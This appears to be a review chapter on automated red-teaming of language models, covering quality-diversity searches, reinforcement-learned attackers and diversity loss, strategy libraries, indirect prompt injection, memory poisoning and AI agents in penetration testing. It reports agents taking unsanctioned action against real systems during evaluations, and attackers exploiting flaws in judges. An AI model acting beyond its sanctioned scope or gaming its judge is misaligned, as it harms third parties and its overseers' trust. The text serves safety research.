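One response to coarse categories is to replace them with continuous scales. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rated prompts from 0 to 1 on how indirectly they make their request and how much authority the speaker claims. They divided each scale into 25 parts, giving 625 cells, and used MAP-Elites with 15,000 queries per target to fill them. The resulting map shows testers whether a model's failures are scattered or form large connected regions.

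| Target | Cells filled | Filled cells above the harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 370 of 394 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 146 of 227 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0 of 452 |

The search filled the most cells against the model that it never broke. A cell counts as filled once the search has placed any prompt there, even if the response was harmless, so a nearly full archive can belong to a model that resisted every attack. The finer grid removes the crude division into ten styles, but the researchers still chose its two scales, and attacks that differ only in some third respect will compete for the same cell.

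*T-MAP* changed the judge to rate what an agent does instead of what it writes. Its targets are agents that can use tools such as email and a file system. The judge gives one of four grades: the agent refused, its actions ended in an error, it did part of the harm, or it did all of it. The archive stores a record of the agent's actions next to each prompt, and the attacker model uses the records of both successes and failures to write the next prompt.

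Against an agent built on GPT-5-mini, 57.8% of the prompts in *T-MAP*'s final archives led to the full harm, averaged over five sets of tools. The figure was 32.5% for an evolutionary search modelled on Rainbow Teaming, without the action records. The agent refused only 23.1% of that search's prompts, so in more than 40% of cases it neither refused nor completed the harmful task. A judge that looked only for refusals would have counted all of those cases as successes. *T-MAP* also found more distinct sequences of successful actions, 21.8 per set of tools compared with 12.8. It includes this count because an archive can be full without being diverse. Its archive has eight risk categories and eight styles, which makes it smaller than Rainbow Teaming's, and it is equally fixed.

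### Archives without fixed categories

An archive doesn't need cells. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes "unstructured" archives, which admit a new solution if its features lie at least a distance l from those of every solution already stored. The designer doesn't have to list the kinds of solution in advance, and the archive can spread into regions nobody expected. But the designer still has to choose how to measure distance, which is hard for text because prompts with almost no words in common can mean the same thing, while a single "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning.

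Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested how much depends on that decision. Their search sorts prompts into groups, or "species", as they arrive, instead of using a grid, and picks parents from within the groups or across them. They tested two measures of similarity, each with two rules for forming groups. One measure compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and the other asks a model whether two prompts imply each other. The "leader" rule adds a prompt to a group if it resembles the group's best member, while the "chain" rule only requires it to be close to well-connected members anywhere in the group.

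Every version started from the same 50 prompts and had 2,000 attempts, and the researchers ran each one ten times. The table gives the median results, with the mean score of each run's 50 best prompts in the last column.

| Similarity | Rule | Groups | Score of the best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
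| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| No grouping | – | – | 0.60 |

The version with only two groups tied for the highest score, and the version with 89 scored much lower. The runs varied too much for Shelar and Desell to say that the chain rule is reliably better. They did find that more groups did not bring more variety, and that the best prompts became more alike over time in every version.

A search can end up with two groups because similar prompts are linked in chains. A question about cake recipes resembles one about baking powder, which resembles one about acids, so cookery and chemistry end up in the same group. In a trial on 3,139 stored prompts, the chain rule with the implication measure put 80.6% of grouped prompts in a group whose main topic differed from their own, compared with 1.7% with embeddings. Among the highest-scoring prompts in the full searches, embeddings with chains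 produced 21 groups covering 20 of the starting topics. Implication with chains left 70 prompts that belonged to no group. These covered just seven topics, and 34 of them descended from the same starting prompt.

This approach removes both of Rainbow Teaming's acknowledged limits, because groups can form without a list and no grid caps their number. The similarity threshold, the 50 starting prompts and the scoring method are still fixed. The score comes from one category of OpenAI's moderation tool. The groups have no names, so a tester who wants to know what kinds of attack the search has found must read the prompts or label them afterwards, as the researchers did by tracing them back to the starting topics.

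*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) keeps named categories but lets the list of them grow. It attacks models that accept images as well as text. The archive is a tree with the overall objective at the root, broad categories of strategy branching from it, and specific strategies under each category. A language model starts from a single example and proposes one to three categories containing three to six strategies in total. The system tries each strategy and records its success rate and the most common reason for failure.

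In every later round the system either improves an existing strategy or invents a new one. It improves the most successful strategy that it has not yet revised twice, provided that the strategy's success rate is above a threshold

τ = max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1},

where N is the number of strategies so far. With five strategies in the tree the threshold is about 27%, and from 12 onwards it stays at 10%. The system therefore demands a lot of a strategy early on, when there is still room to look for others, and settles for less later. If no strategy qualifies, the language model reads the whole tree, proposes something different from everything in it, and either files the new strategy under an existing category or creates a new one.

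Li and colleagues tested whether the tree matters by replacing it with a plain list of strategies. Against GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8%, and a measure of how evenly the strategies were spread fell from 2.71 to 2.54. Against two other targets, the success rate fell by 1.6 and 4.2 points. They report that new strategies written from the plain list were often small variations on old ones. Fifteen strategies produced with the tree were up to 7.2% further apart than a set assembled from 15 published methods. The margin is modest, but the search started from only one example.

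*TreeTeaming* comes closest to an archive that grows its own categories, but it stops at 15 strategies, while the original grid has 100 cells. The researchers chose 15 to balance success against cost, after finding that each additional strategy improved success by less. The objective and the judge stay fixed during the search, and every strategy must use the same 11 tools for making and altering images. The system can add a category to the tree that needs a different tool, but it cannot try it.

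All these systems store what they learn outside the attacker model, in a grid, a set of groups or a tree, and the model itself does not change during the search. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) criticises Rainbow Teaming for this and trains the attack generators instead.

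## Attackers that learn, and why they narrow

Training changes the attacker model itself, so it writes different attacks even when given the same instructions. The usual method is reinforcement learning. After each batch of attacks, the training procedure adjusts the attacker's parameters so that attacks the judge scored high become more likely and those it scored low become less likely.

Many recent systems use a version called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes several attacks for the same goal, and the procedure compares each attack's reward r with the others in its group:

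A = (r − m) / σ,

where m is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Suppose two attacks out of ten succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success gets A = 2 and each failure gets A = −0.5. Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every A is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The calculation takes no account of whether the two successes are alike, or whether the attacker has used them a thousand times before.

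This leads to diversity loss, where an attacker model's output narrows to a few kinds of attack. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because training reinforces the first few attacks that work and doesn't reward the attacker for trying new ones.

Suppose an attacker uses three kinds of attack, A, B and C, which succeed 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and starts by using each equally often. In a simplified model of training, each kind's share of the next round equals its share of the successes in the current one.

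| Rounds of training | A | B | C | Success rate | Chance that two attacks differ in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% | 54% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 53% | 35% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% | 56% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% | 59% | 6% |

After five rounds the attacker uses C about once in 8,000 attempts, although C still works one time in ten. A tester who looks only at the success rate will see steady improvement. If all three kinds of attack worked equally well, their shares would stay the same on average, but in small batches one kind could still take over by luck.

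Real training is usually less abrupt because designers penalise the attacker for straying from its original way of writing, as Perez and colleagues did. Hong and colleagues tried several strengths of this penalty. Stronger penalties produced more varied attacks but fewer successful ones, and no strength matched their proposed method on both.

### Measuring the loss

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained attackers with GRPO, some against a fixed target and some alongside a target that was learning to resist. The best attackers succeeded on at least 90% of the test goals against GPT-4.1, but training had narrowed them to a few ways of presenting a request.

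Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce and measure this narrowing. The attacker was an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was a smaller open model, Phi-4-mini. Each round updated the attacker twice, with success as its only reward, and then updated the target once, training it to refuse attacks that had just worked while still answering harmless requests. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds, so each attacker had 24 updates and each target had 12.

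After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that played no part in its training. Tava used embeddings to measure how far apart the attacks were. If d(b, u) is the average distance between the attacks for request b after u updates, then *Attack Diversity Retention*, or ADR, is

ADR(u) = [sum of d(b, u) over all requests b] / [sum of d(b, 0) over the same requests].

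An ADR of 1 means attacks for the same request are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, for an ADR of 0.60. Tava counted diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. Tava measured success on the test requests against the original target, without any of its updates, to separate the attacker's progress from the target's.

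| | ADR after round 4 | After round 8 | After round 12 | First attempts that succeeded, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% → 85% |
| Run 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% → 58% |
| Run 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% → 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after round 12. By the last update, at least one of the eight attacks for each test request succeeded. A tester who counted the best of eight tries would therefore have given each attacker a perfect score, even though its attacks had become much more alike.

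Diversity rose at first in two of the runs. In the first run, ADR reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in the second it reached 1.66 after two updates. A researcher who ran only a short experiment could easily have concluded that training makes attacks more varied. ADR also fluctuated later. In the first run, it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again.

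Tava also used automatic labels to sort successful attacks into seven families of strategy. One family accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three training batches, and 63% in the last three. But the runs narrowed differently. After the final update, this family made up 79% of successes in the first run and only 32% in the third, where three other families had between 17% and 30% each. Both runs ended with an ADR of 0.63, so ADR measures how similar the attacks have become but not how many strategies are left.

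Part of the decline in diversity comes from attacks getting longer. By the end, attacks in two of the runs were about twice as long as before training, and longer attacks tend to have embeddings that are closer together even when the attacker is untrained. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Their confidence intervals were all below 1 but extended above 0.75, so diversity still fell in every run but may have fallen by less than a quarter.

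The test was also small. It used 26 requests, and only 25 could be compared because the untrained attacker produced too few valid attacks for one of them. Tava decided to stop after round 12, having already seen results from update 22 that were below the threshold in all three runs. When values fluctuate this much, stopping at a favourable moment can exaggerate an effect. Tava generated new attacks for the final check, but from the same attackers and for the same requests. Nobody reviewed the attacks by hand.

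### Where the narrowing starts

An adapting target might increase diversity by forcing the attacker to find new approaches, or reduce it by blocking so many that only a few remain. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared an attacker trained against an adapting target with one trained against a fixed target. After 12 updates, ADR was 0.891 with the adapting target and 0.496 with the fixed one. Adaptation seems to have delayed the narrowing, though it did not prevent it. The delay gives some support to the idea that a contest between attacker and defender sustains novelty.

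The size of the delay is uncertain because each condition was run only once. In the earlier experiment, which also used an adapting target, all three runs had dipped below 0.75 by their twelfth update.

Tava found both ingredients of the toy calculation in these runs. Some attacks had a lasting advantage. Even against the fixed target, attacks most similar to a success from the previous batch succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those most similar to a failure. From the first batch onwards, successful attacks were also less varied than the full set of attacks, so rewarding success pulled the attacker towards a narrower group. Making smaller updates had little effect on diversity. Tava concludes that the reward for success alone is the likely cause of the narrowing, but did not test this by changing the reward.

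### Paying for novelty

A designer can reward novelty as well as success. In the toy example, suppose the designer divides the reward for each kind of attack by that kind's current share, so that rarer kinds get a larger reward. The shares then settle at 60%, 30% and 10%, so the attacker still uses the most successful kind most often but keeps using the other two.

Hong and colleagues used a similar method in 2024, which they called curiosity-driven red teaming. They gave the attacker one reward for sharing few word sequences with its earlier prompts and another for differing from them in meaning, as measured by embeddings. They also added a bonus for randomness, which by itself did little to increase variety. Against models trained to follow instructions, their attacker found more prompts that drew toxic responses than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and the prompts were more varied.

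Their best-known result is a set of 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from a Llama 2 chat model. The model had produced no toxic responses in its developer's own test, and the attacker had only 137 million parameters. But some of these successes look like mistakes by the automatic toxicity classifier that judged the responses. In one published example, the target denied that college football was a real activity. In another, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, the target told the user that a language model could not become a doctor. Both answers are wrong, but they are hardly toxic. A reward for novelty may even make this problem worse, since it rewards the attacker for finding new classifier errors as well as new ways to draw toxic responses from the target.

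Hong and colleagues acknowledged that designers have to tune the weight of the novelty reward so that novelty doesn't come at the expense of successful attacks. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reported that rewarding prompts for differing in meaning from earlier ones encourages diversity at first but becomes less effective as training continues.

### Giving the attacker many goals

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had a language model generate thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker had to pursue the goal it was given, so it could no longer earn full reward by repeating one attack that worked for a different goal.

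Attacks on different goals still tended to follow the same pattern, so the researchers let the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewarded attempts that succeeded and differed from its earlier ones. In one version, they first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, in order to reward changes in style or tactics rather than subject. They also had to penalise length, because the attacker could make its attacks look different by adding arbitrary text.

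In the main test, attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 tried to get unsafe responses from GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Overall diversity | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
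| Generated goals, reward for differing from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with difference measured by style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Every trained attacker was less varied than the untrained one, but Beutel and colleagues' method kept far more of the original variety than older methods did, with a modest drop in success. Results varied widely between runs, especially for the curiosity-driven attacker. Human readers also found its attacks fairly uniform, even though its diversity score was four times that of plain reinforcement learning.

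The success rates in the table come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks whether a response is unsafe in general. When the researchers checked whether attacks achieved their specific goals, the rate was 15% for generated goals alone and 3% for the versions with several attempts. The attackers' reward combined the two tests, but the attackers mostly learned to elicit responses that the moderation tool would flag, regardless of the goals.

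A second experiment used only the goal-specific tests. The attacker had to use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the target would read, such as the output of a tool. The attackers trained with several attempts succeeded 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. Overall diversity was 0.20, only slightly below the untrained attacker's 0.23. A wide range of goals therefore seems to protect diversity best when the attacker can earn its reward only by meeting those goals.

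### New wording, same strategy

More recent work suggests that rewarding differences in wording can fail to fix the underlying problem. In the toy example, suppose the attacker can phrase A in eight ways, and the novelty measure counts each phrasing as a separate kind of attack. With the reward for rarity, A will now make up 92% of attacks. The measure will count ten kinds in regular use, even though B and C have almost disappeared.

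Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two methods of keeping the attacker's word choice more random during training. The first had almost no effect on attack diversity. The second raised embedding diversity from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. When the researchers read the attacks, they saw that the attacker trained with the second method varied surface details but presented its requests in much the same way. They concluded that a remedy probably has to reward differences in strategy.

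This also matters for defence, because developers train models to resist the attacks their testers find. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing methods for training attackers that use indirect prompt injection. One succeeded in 69% of its attempts during training and the other in 33%. The researchers then trained a copy of the target on each method's attacks and tested both copies on three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Under the strongest of these, the copy trained against the more successful attacker failed 47.5% of the time, and the other copy 27.5%.

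He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition, since thousands of rephrased versions of one strategy may teach a model to resist only that strategy. Their own system breaks successful attacks into reusable components and rewards the attacker for a success that known components can't explain. On a standard benchmark for agents that use tools, three models trained with this system failed between 0% and 10% of the time against attackers that adapted to them. But the system also trains the target in a new way, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new reward.

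### A general-purpose attacker

Most trained attackers learn from a single safety classifier, so they look only for failures it can detect. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to build an attacker that would accept any goal described in plain language, including goals it wasn't trained on. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, suggested ways to pursue them, and wrote a checklist for the judge.

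The best version of the attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model, succeeded in 85% of attempts on the kinds of goal it had trained on, up from 34% before training. On new kinds of goal, its success rate rose from 21% to 29%. The researchers measured success on the new goals with separate detectors from an open-source testing tool, so the attacker could not have learned their quirks during training. On some of these goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the generated instructions had drifted away from what the detector checked for.

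The untrained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers, so training did not by itself increase diversity. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so greater success does not always mean less diversity. The detailed instructions may have contributed to the variety, since Padmakumar and colleagues observed that the attacks often used the examples and suggestions supplied, which differed between prompts. In earlier experiments with a single goal, the attacks were simpler and the attacker more often exploited flaws in the judge.

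The researchers also tried adding a diversity term to the reward, which favored attacks that differed from a fixed collection of the untrained model's attacks. In one configuration, success fell slightly on familiar goals but rose on new ones, and the successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. In what had previously been the best configuration, the term made training collapse, and the attacker almost never succeeded. The researchers couldn't explain the collapse and lacked the computing power to investigate. All their results come from single runs, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two outcomes.

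Because the diversity term compares attacks with a fixed collection, an attacker could earn the reward by finding one unusual attack and repeating it.

### Storing strategies instead of training

A system can also learn without changing any model's parameters, by recording which strategies work. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a library of strategies, each a small program that transforms a test prompt. For each prompt, a language model chooses a strategy, gets the result, and may add another strategy on top. A memory stores past cases and the success rate and cost of each strategy and combination. The language model uses these records, including similar past cases, to choose what to try next, and is also supposed to try strategies it has rarely used.

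A second agent expands the library. It searches recent research papers for new attacks, scores them for novelty and reported performance, and writes code for the promising ones. It also proposes attacks that combine ideas from several papers. The system tests all the additions and revises any that fail too often. In the main experiment, the library began with four strategies designed by people, and the agent added eight more.

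AutoRedTeamer had an 82% success rate against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for the best rival. It needed about 14 language model calls per test prompt, while one tree-search method needed 762. It reached 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that resisted most of the other methods almost completely. The next best result, 14%, came from a single expert-written attack that was also one of the four strategies in the original library. A rival did better on GPT-4o, with 76% against AutoRedTeamer's 69%.

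Zhou and colleagues tested what the additions contributed by running the system on Llama-3.1-70B with parts of the library removed. It succeeded 75% of the time with only the four human strategies, 78% with only the eight additions, and 82% with all twelve. The additions helped, but tripling the library raised the success rate by only seven points. The researchers also say that the system's test prompts are about as varied as a benchmark written by people, but their evidence for this is weaker, because they show a plot of embeddings from three risk categories and give no measurement.

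A library protects against one form of diversity loss, because a stored strategy remains available however rarely the system uses it. In the toy example, by contrast, training makes the attacker almost stop producing C. But recorded success rates can still steer the system towards the same few strategies, and the entry test favours strategies that work often, so one like C, which works one time in ten, would probably not pass without improvement. The library also depends heavily on published research for new ideas, so it is better suited to keeping up with known kinds of attack than to finding a weakness nobody has written about.

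## Agents that test software and networks

The attacker models described so far write an attack input and learn from the target's response. An AI agent that tests software or a network also runs programs, opens connections and changes files. Al-Sinani, Mitchell and Al-Hosni surveyed work on AI in penetration testing from late 2022 to early 2026. During that period, language models went from advising human testers to doing parts of the testing themselves.

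### The agent loop

An agent repeatedly observes, chooses a tool, runs it, and uses what it learned in the next step. Suppose an agent has permission to test a practice server and has to reach a file that its account should not be able to open. It first runs a tool that lists the server's services. One looks worth examining, so the agent chooses a second tool, runs it, and gets an error. The error rules out one explanation and suggests another, which the agent tests next.

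In symbols, the agent chooses an action aₜ on the basis of its goal and its record of the test so far, mₜ. The action produces an observation oₜ, and the record for the next step is

mₜ₊₁ = update(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

A long test produces more output than a model can process at once, so updating the record of the test usually means shortening or dropping something. The software around the model that runs the tools and manages this record is called a harness or scaffold.

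The harness can matter as much as the model. *APT-Agent* (2026) compares three systems that all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against seven vulnerable services with ten runs each. The paper's own system completed the test in 84% of runs, and the other two in 49% and 19%. Using a model as an agent instead of a chatbot also seems to help beginners. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Both novices and technically trained people found the harder exercises very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People without security expertise can now solve all of them with agents, but the models have also improved since then, so the harness doesn't account for the whole gain.

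Acting also makes a test harder to repeat, because an agent can change its target. Asking a chatbot a question in a fresh conversation leaves the model unchanged, but an agent that enters too many wrong passwords may lock the account, and then even the right password will fail. The tester has to restore the target before the next run so that both runs test the same thing. Even within a single run, the agent's actions can make its record of the target out of date.

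An agent with internet access may also reach systems that nobody asked it to test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran one security challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that same summer.

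### Fuzzers and agents that reason about a program

A grey-box fuzzer also gets feedback from each attempt, but the feedback is little more than whether the input reached new code. Like novelty search, it rewards new behaviour instead of progress towards a particular failure.

Suppose a program opens a file only if the first four bytes spell CAKE. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has a one in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) chance of passing. If the program checks one byte at a time, it runs slightly further on a file that starts with C. The fuzzer keeps that file and works on the second byte. It needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts if it tries every value in turn. But if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct file reaches no new code, so the fuzzer gets no guidance unless somebody supplies a sample file. An agent that can read the source code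 finds the word CAKE and writes a valid file on its first try.

Fuzzers also depend on a bug oracle, usually a crash. An online shop that accepts the same voucher twice does not crash, and the second use may run the same code as the first. An agent that infers what vouchers are for could notice the mistake, but it could also report a flaw in code that works as its owner intended. When a fuzzer crashes a program, anyone can rerun the input to confirm the crash. A fuzzer can also try huge numbers of inputs, using little compute on each. The two methods therefore work well together, with an agent deciding where to look and a fuzzer or another program checking whether the suspected fault is real.

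Most finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge combined them in some way. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

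AI developers and their testers reported much stronger results in 2026. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model also got a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI says the model found exploitable zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in browsers and operating systems.

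Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some way behind. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. On 41 tasks involving a browser component, it never achieved the most serious outcome the benchmark measures, while the strongest models in the comparison achieved it on an average of 20.

Software makers are also fixing far more flaws. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that large vendors now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credits AI with making it faster to find and fix them. But the totals include flaws that people and fuzzers found, so they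 don't measure how many flaws AI agents found.

Defenders can use agents to examine a system's configuration as well as its code. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform. Its staff fixed several real problems, one of which would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

### A test on 300 servers

Penetration testers often don't know where to look, so their work includes a discovery phase. An agent that is given a program to examine can skip that phase. On 11 June 2026, researchers published a test that includes it. They gave 19 models the same kind of general-purpose security tools and set them against 300 servers, without telling them anything specific about the targets (Tech Times, *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test*, 2026).

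Each server had a vulnerable service alongside secure ones that served as distractions. The simpler servers had one secure service and the harder ones had three. An agent had to find the services, decide which to attack, try an attack, interpret the result and change its approach if it failed. Success rates ranged from 10.7% for the weakest model to 69.3% for the strongest, and models with greater general capability tended to do better.

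A model that knows about security can still fail at this kind of task. Tech Times cites CAIBench, an earlier benchmark on which models answered about 70% of security questions correctly but succeeded in only 20% to 40% of multi-step attack and defence scenarios.

Every server in the test had a weakness for the agent to find, and none had defenders. The agent also did not have to move from one machine to another, which accounts for much of the difficulty of a real penetration test. The 69.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent could break into a company. It also does not show how an agent would behave on a server with no weakness, where it might stop and report that it found nothing, or carry on and cause damage.

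### AISI's hardest network

AISI tests that harder task on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

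AISI then built a new range, Zero Energy, that was meant to be much harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberate route to compromise, whereas AISI had put one in the older ranges for models to discover.

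AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

| Model | Network | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
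| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before on its ranges. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

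Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack by a member of the public would be. First, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so AISI measured the models' capabilities rather than what they will do for an ordinary user. Second, no security team was watching the network. A real company's defenders might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it during the median run of 15 hours. Third, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. It is hard to know how much this helped, since getting that access might have been quick or the hardest part.

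The small number of runs also makes the success rate uncertain. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in twelve runs out of twelve. More importantly, all the runs were on one network, so they are better evidence of how reliably the models can solve Zero Energy than of how many other networks the models could break into.

Still, the advance since April is large, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the range was not trivial. The test also involved open-ended search, because the models had a fixed goal but found attack paths to it that the network's designers had not planted. All twelve successful runs could have relied on the same weakness, so a tester who wants to know how many different routes exist would need to compare the paths taken.

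### Losing track between stages

A review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 gives a much less impressive picture of testing agents. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes the review, by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. They divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to keeping access after a break-in, and found that agents could handle individual stages but often failed to complete the whole sequence. On PentestEval, a benchmark the reviewers cite, only 31% of attempts succeeded from beginning to end.

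Some drop in the success rate is unavoidable in any long task. If an agent had an 85% chance of completing each of seven stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all seven only 0.85⁷ = 32% of the time. But the reviewers found that the stages are not independent, because agents pass mistakes from one to the next. An agent may keep using outdated information, attach a password to the wrong account or machine, or accept plausible-looking output as proof that an action worked. The loop's record m then no longer matches the network, so every later choice is based on false information. The reviewers blame this for most failures to move between machines.

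Better design can reduce the problem. In one evaluation, the research system Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best system it was compared with reached them in 3.

The models behind the studies probably explain part of the contrast with AISI's result. Markovic does not say which models the 111 studies used, but other academic work from 2026 often relies on models older or smaller than the Astra models. APT-Agent ran on GPT-4o, and one of its test runs failed because the agent kept generating the same command. *Let it hack* (2026) used versions of the open model Qwen with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which carried out several real exploits. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an agent built on openly available models and ordinary graphics hardware with a newer one that uses Claude. It notes that early systems struggled to keep track of a test's overall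 context, and concludes from the gap between its two agents that better models and harnesses should let attacks go deeper.

AISI's results show that the best models can now keep track of a long attack well enough to finish it. Zero Energy had no active defenders, however, so losing track may still be a problem on defended networks. On an undefended network, a password that worked an hour ago will usually still work unless the agent has changed something itself. Defenders who reset passwords and disconnect machines would make the agent's record go out of date much faster, and the reviewed systems tended to fail when that happened.

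The reviewers also recommend ways to make agents more dependable testers. A single model should not both carry out an action and decide whether it succeeded. Before an agent tries a password it has found, the system should record where the password came from, who owns it and which target the agent may try it on. After the test, the system should restore every file, permission and scheduled task the agent changed, and the testers should measure how complete the restoration was. Few penetration-testing benchmarks reward this kind of care, although a company that hires a tester would notice if it were missing. A target can also tamper with an agent's memory. In one reviewed study, hostile web pages planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory that persisted into later sessions on other sites.

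### How testing firms use AI

Commercial testers have adopted AI widely but rarely let it act alone. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by CREST, which accredits security testing firms. CREST surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular organisation. The survey, which focused on financial services, found that 21 of the providers (81%) had moved beyond experimenting with AI, and that 65% expected AI to support at least 40% of their testing tasks within a year.

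Most of this use carries little risk of damaging a network. The most common use was writing reports and assessing results, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. CREST's earlier *AI in Penetration Testing*, which covered penetration testing in general, similarly found that 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that 69% of providers had made AI part of their daily work. CREST now offers separate accreditation to firms that want outside confirmation that they use AI properly.

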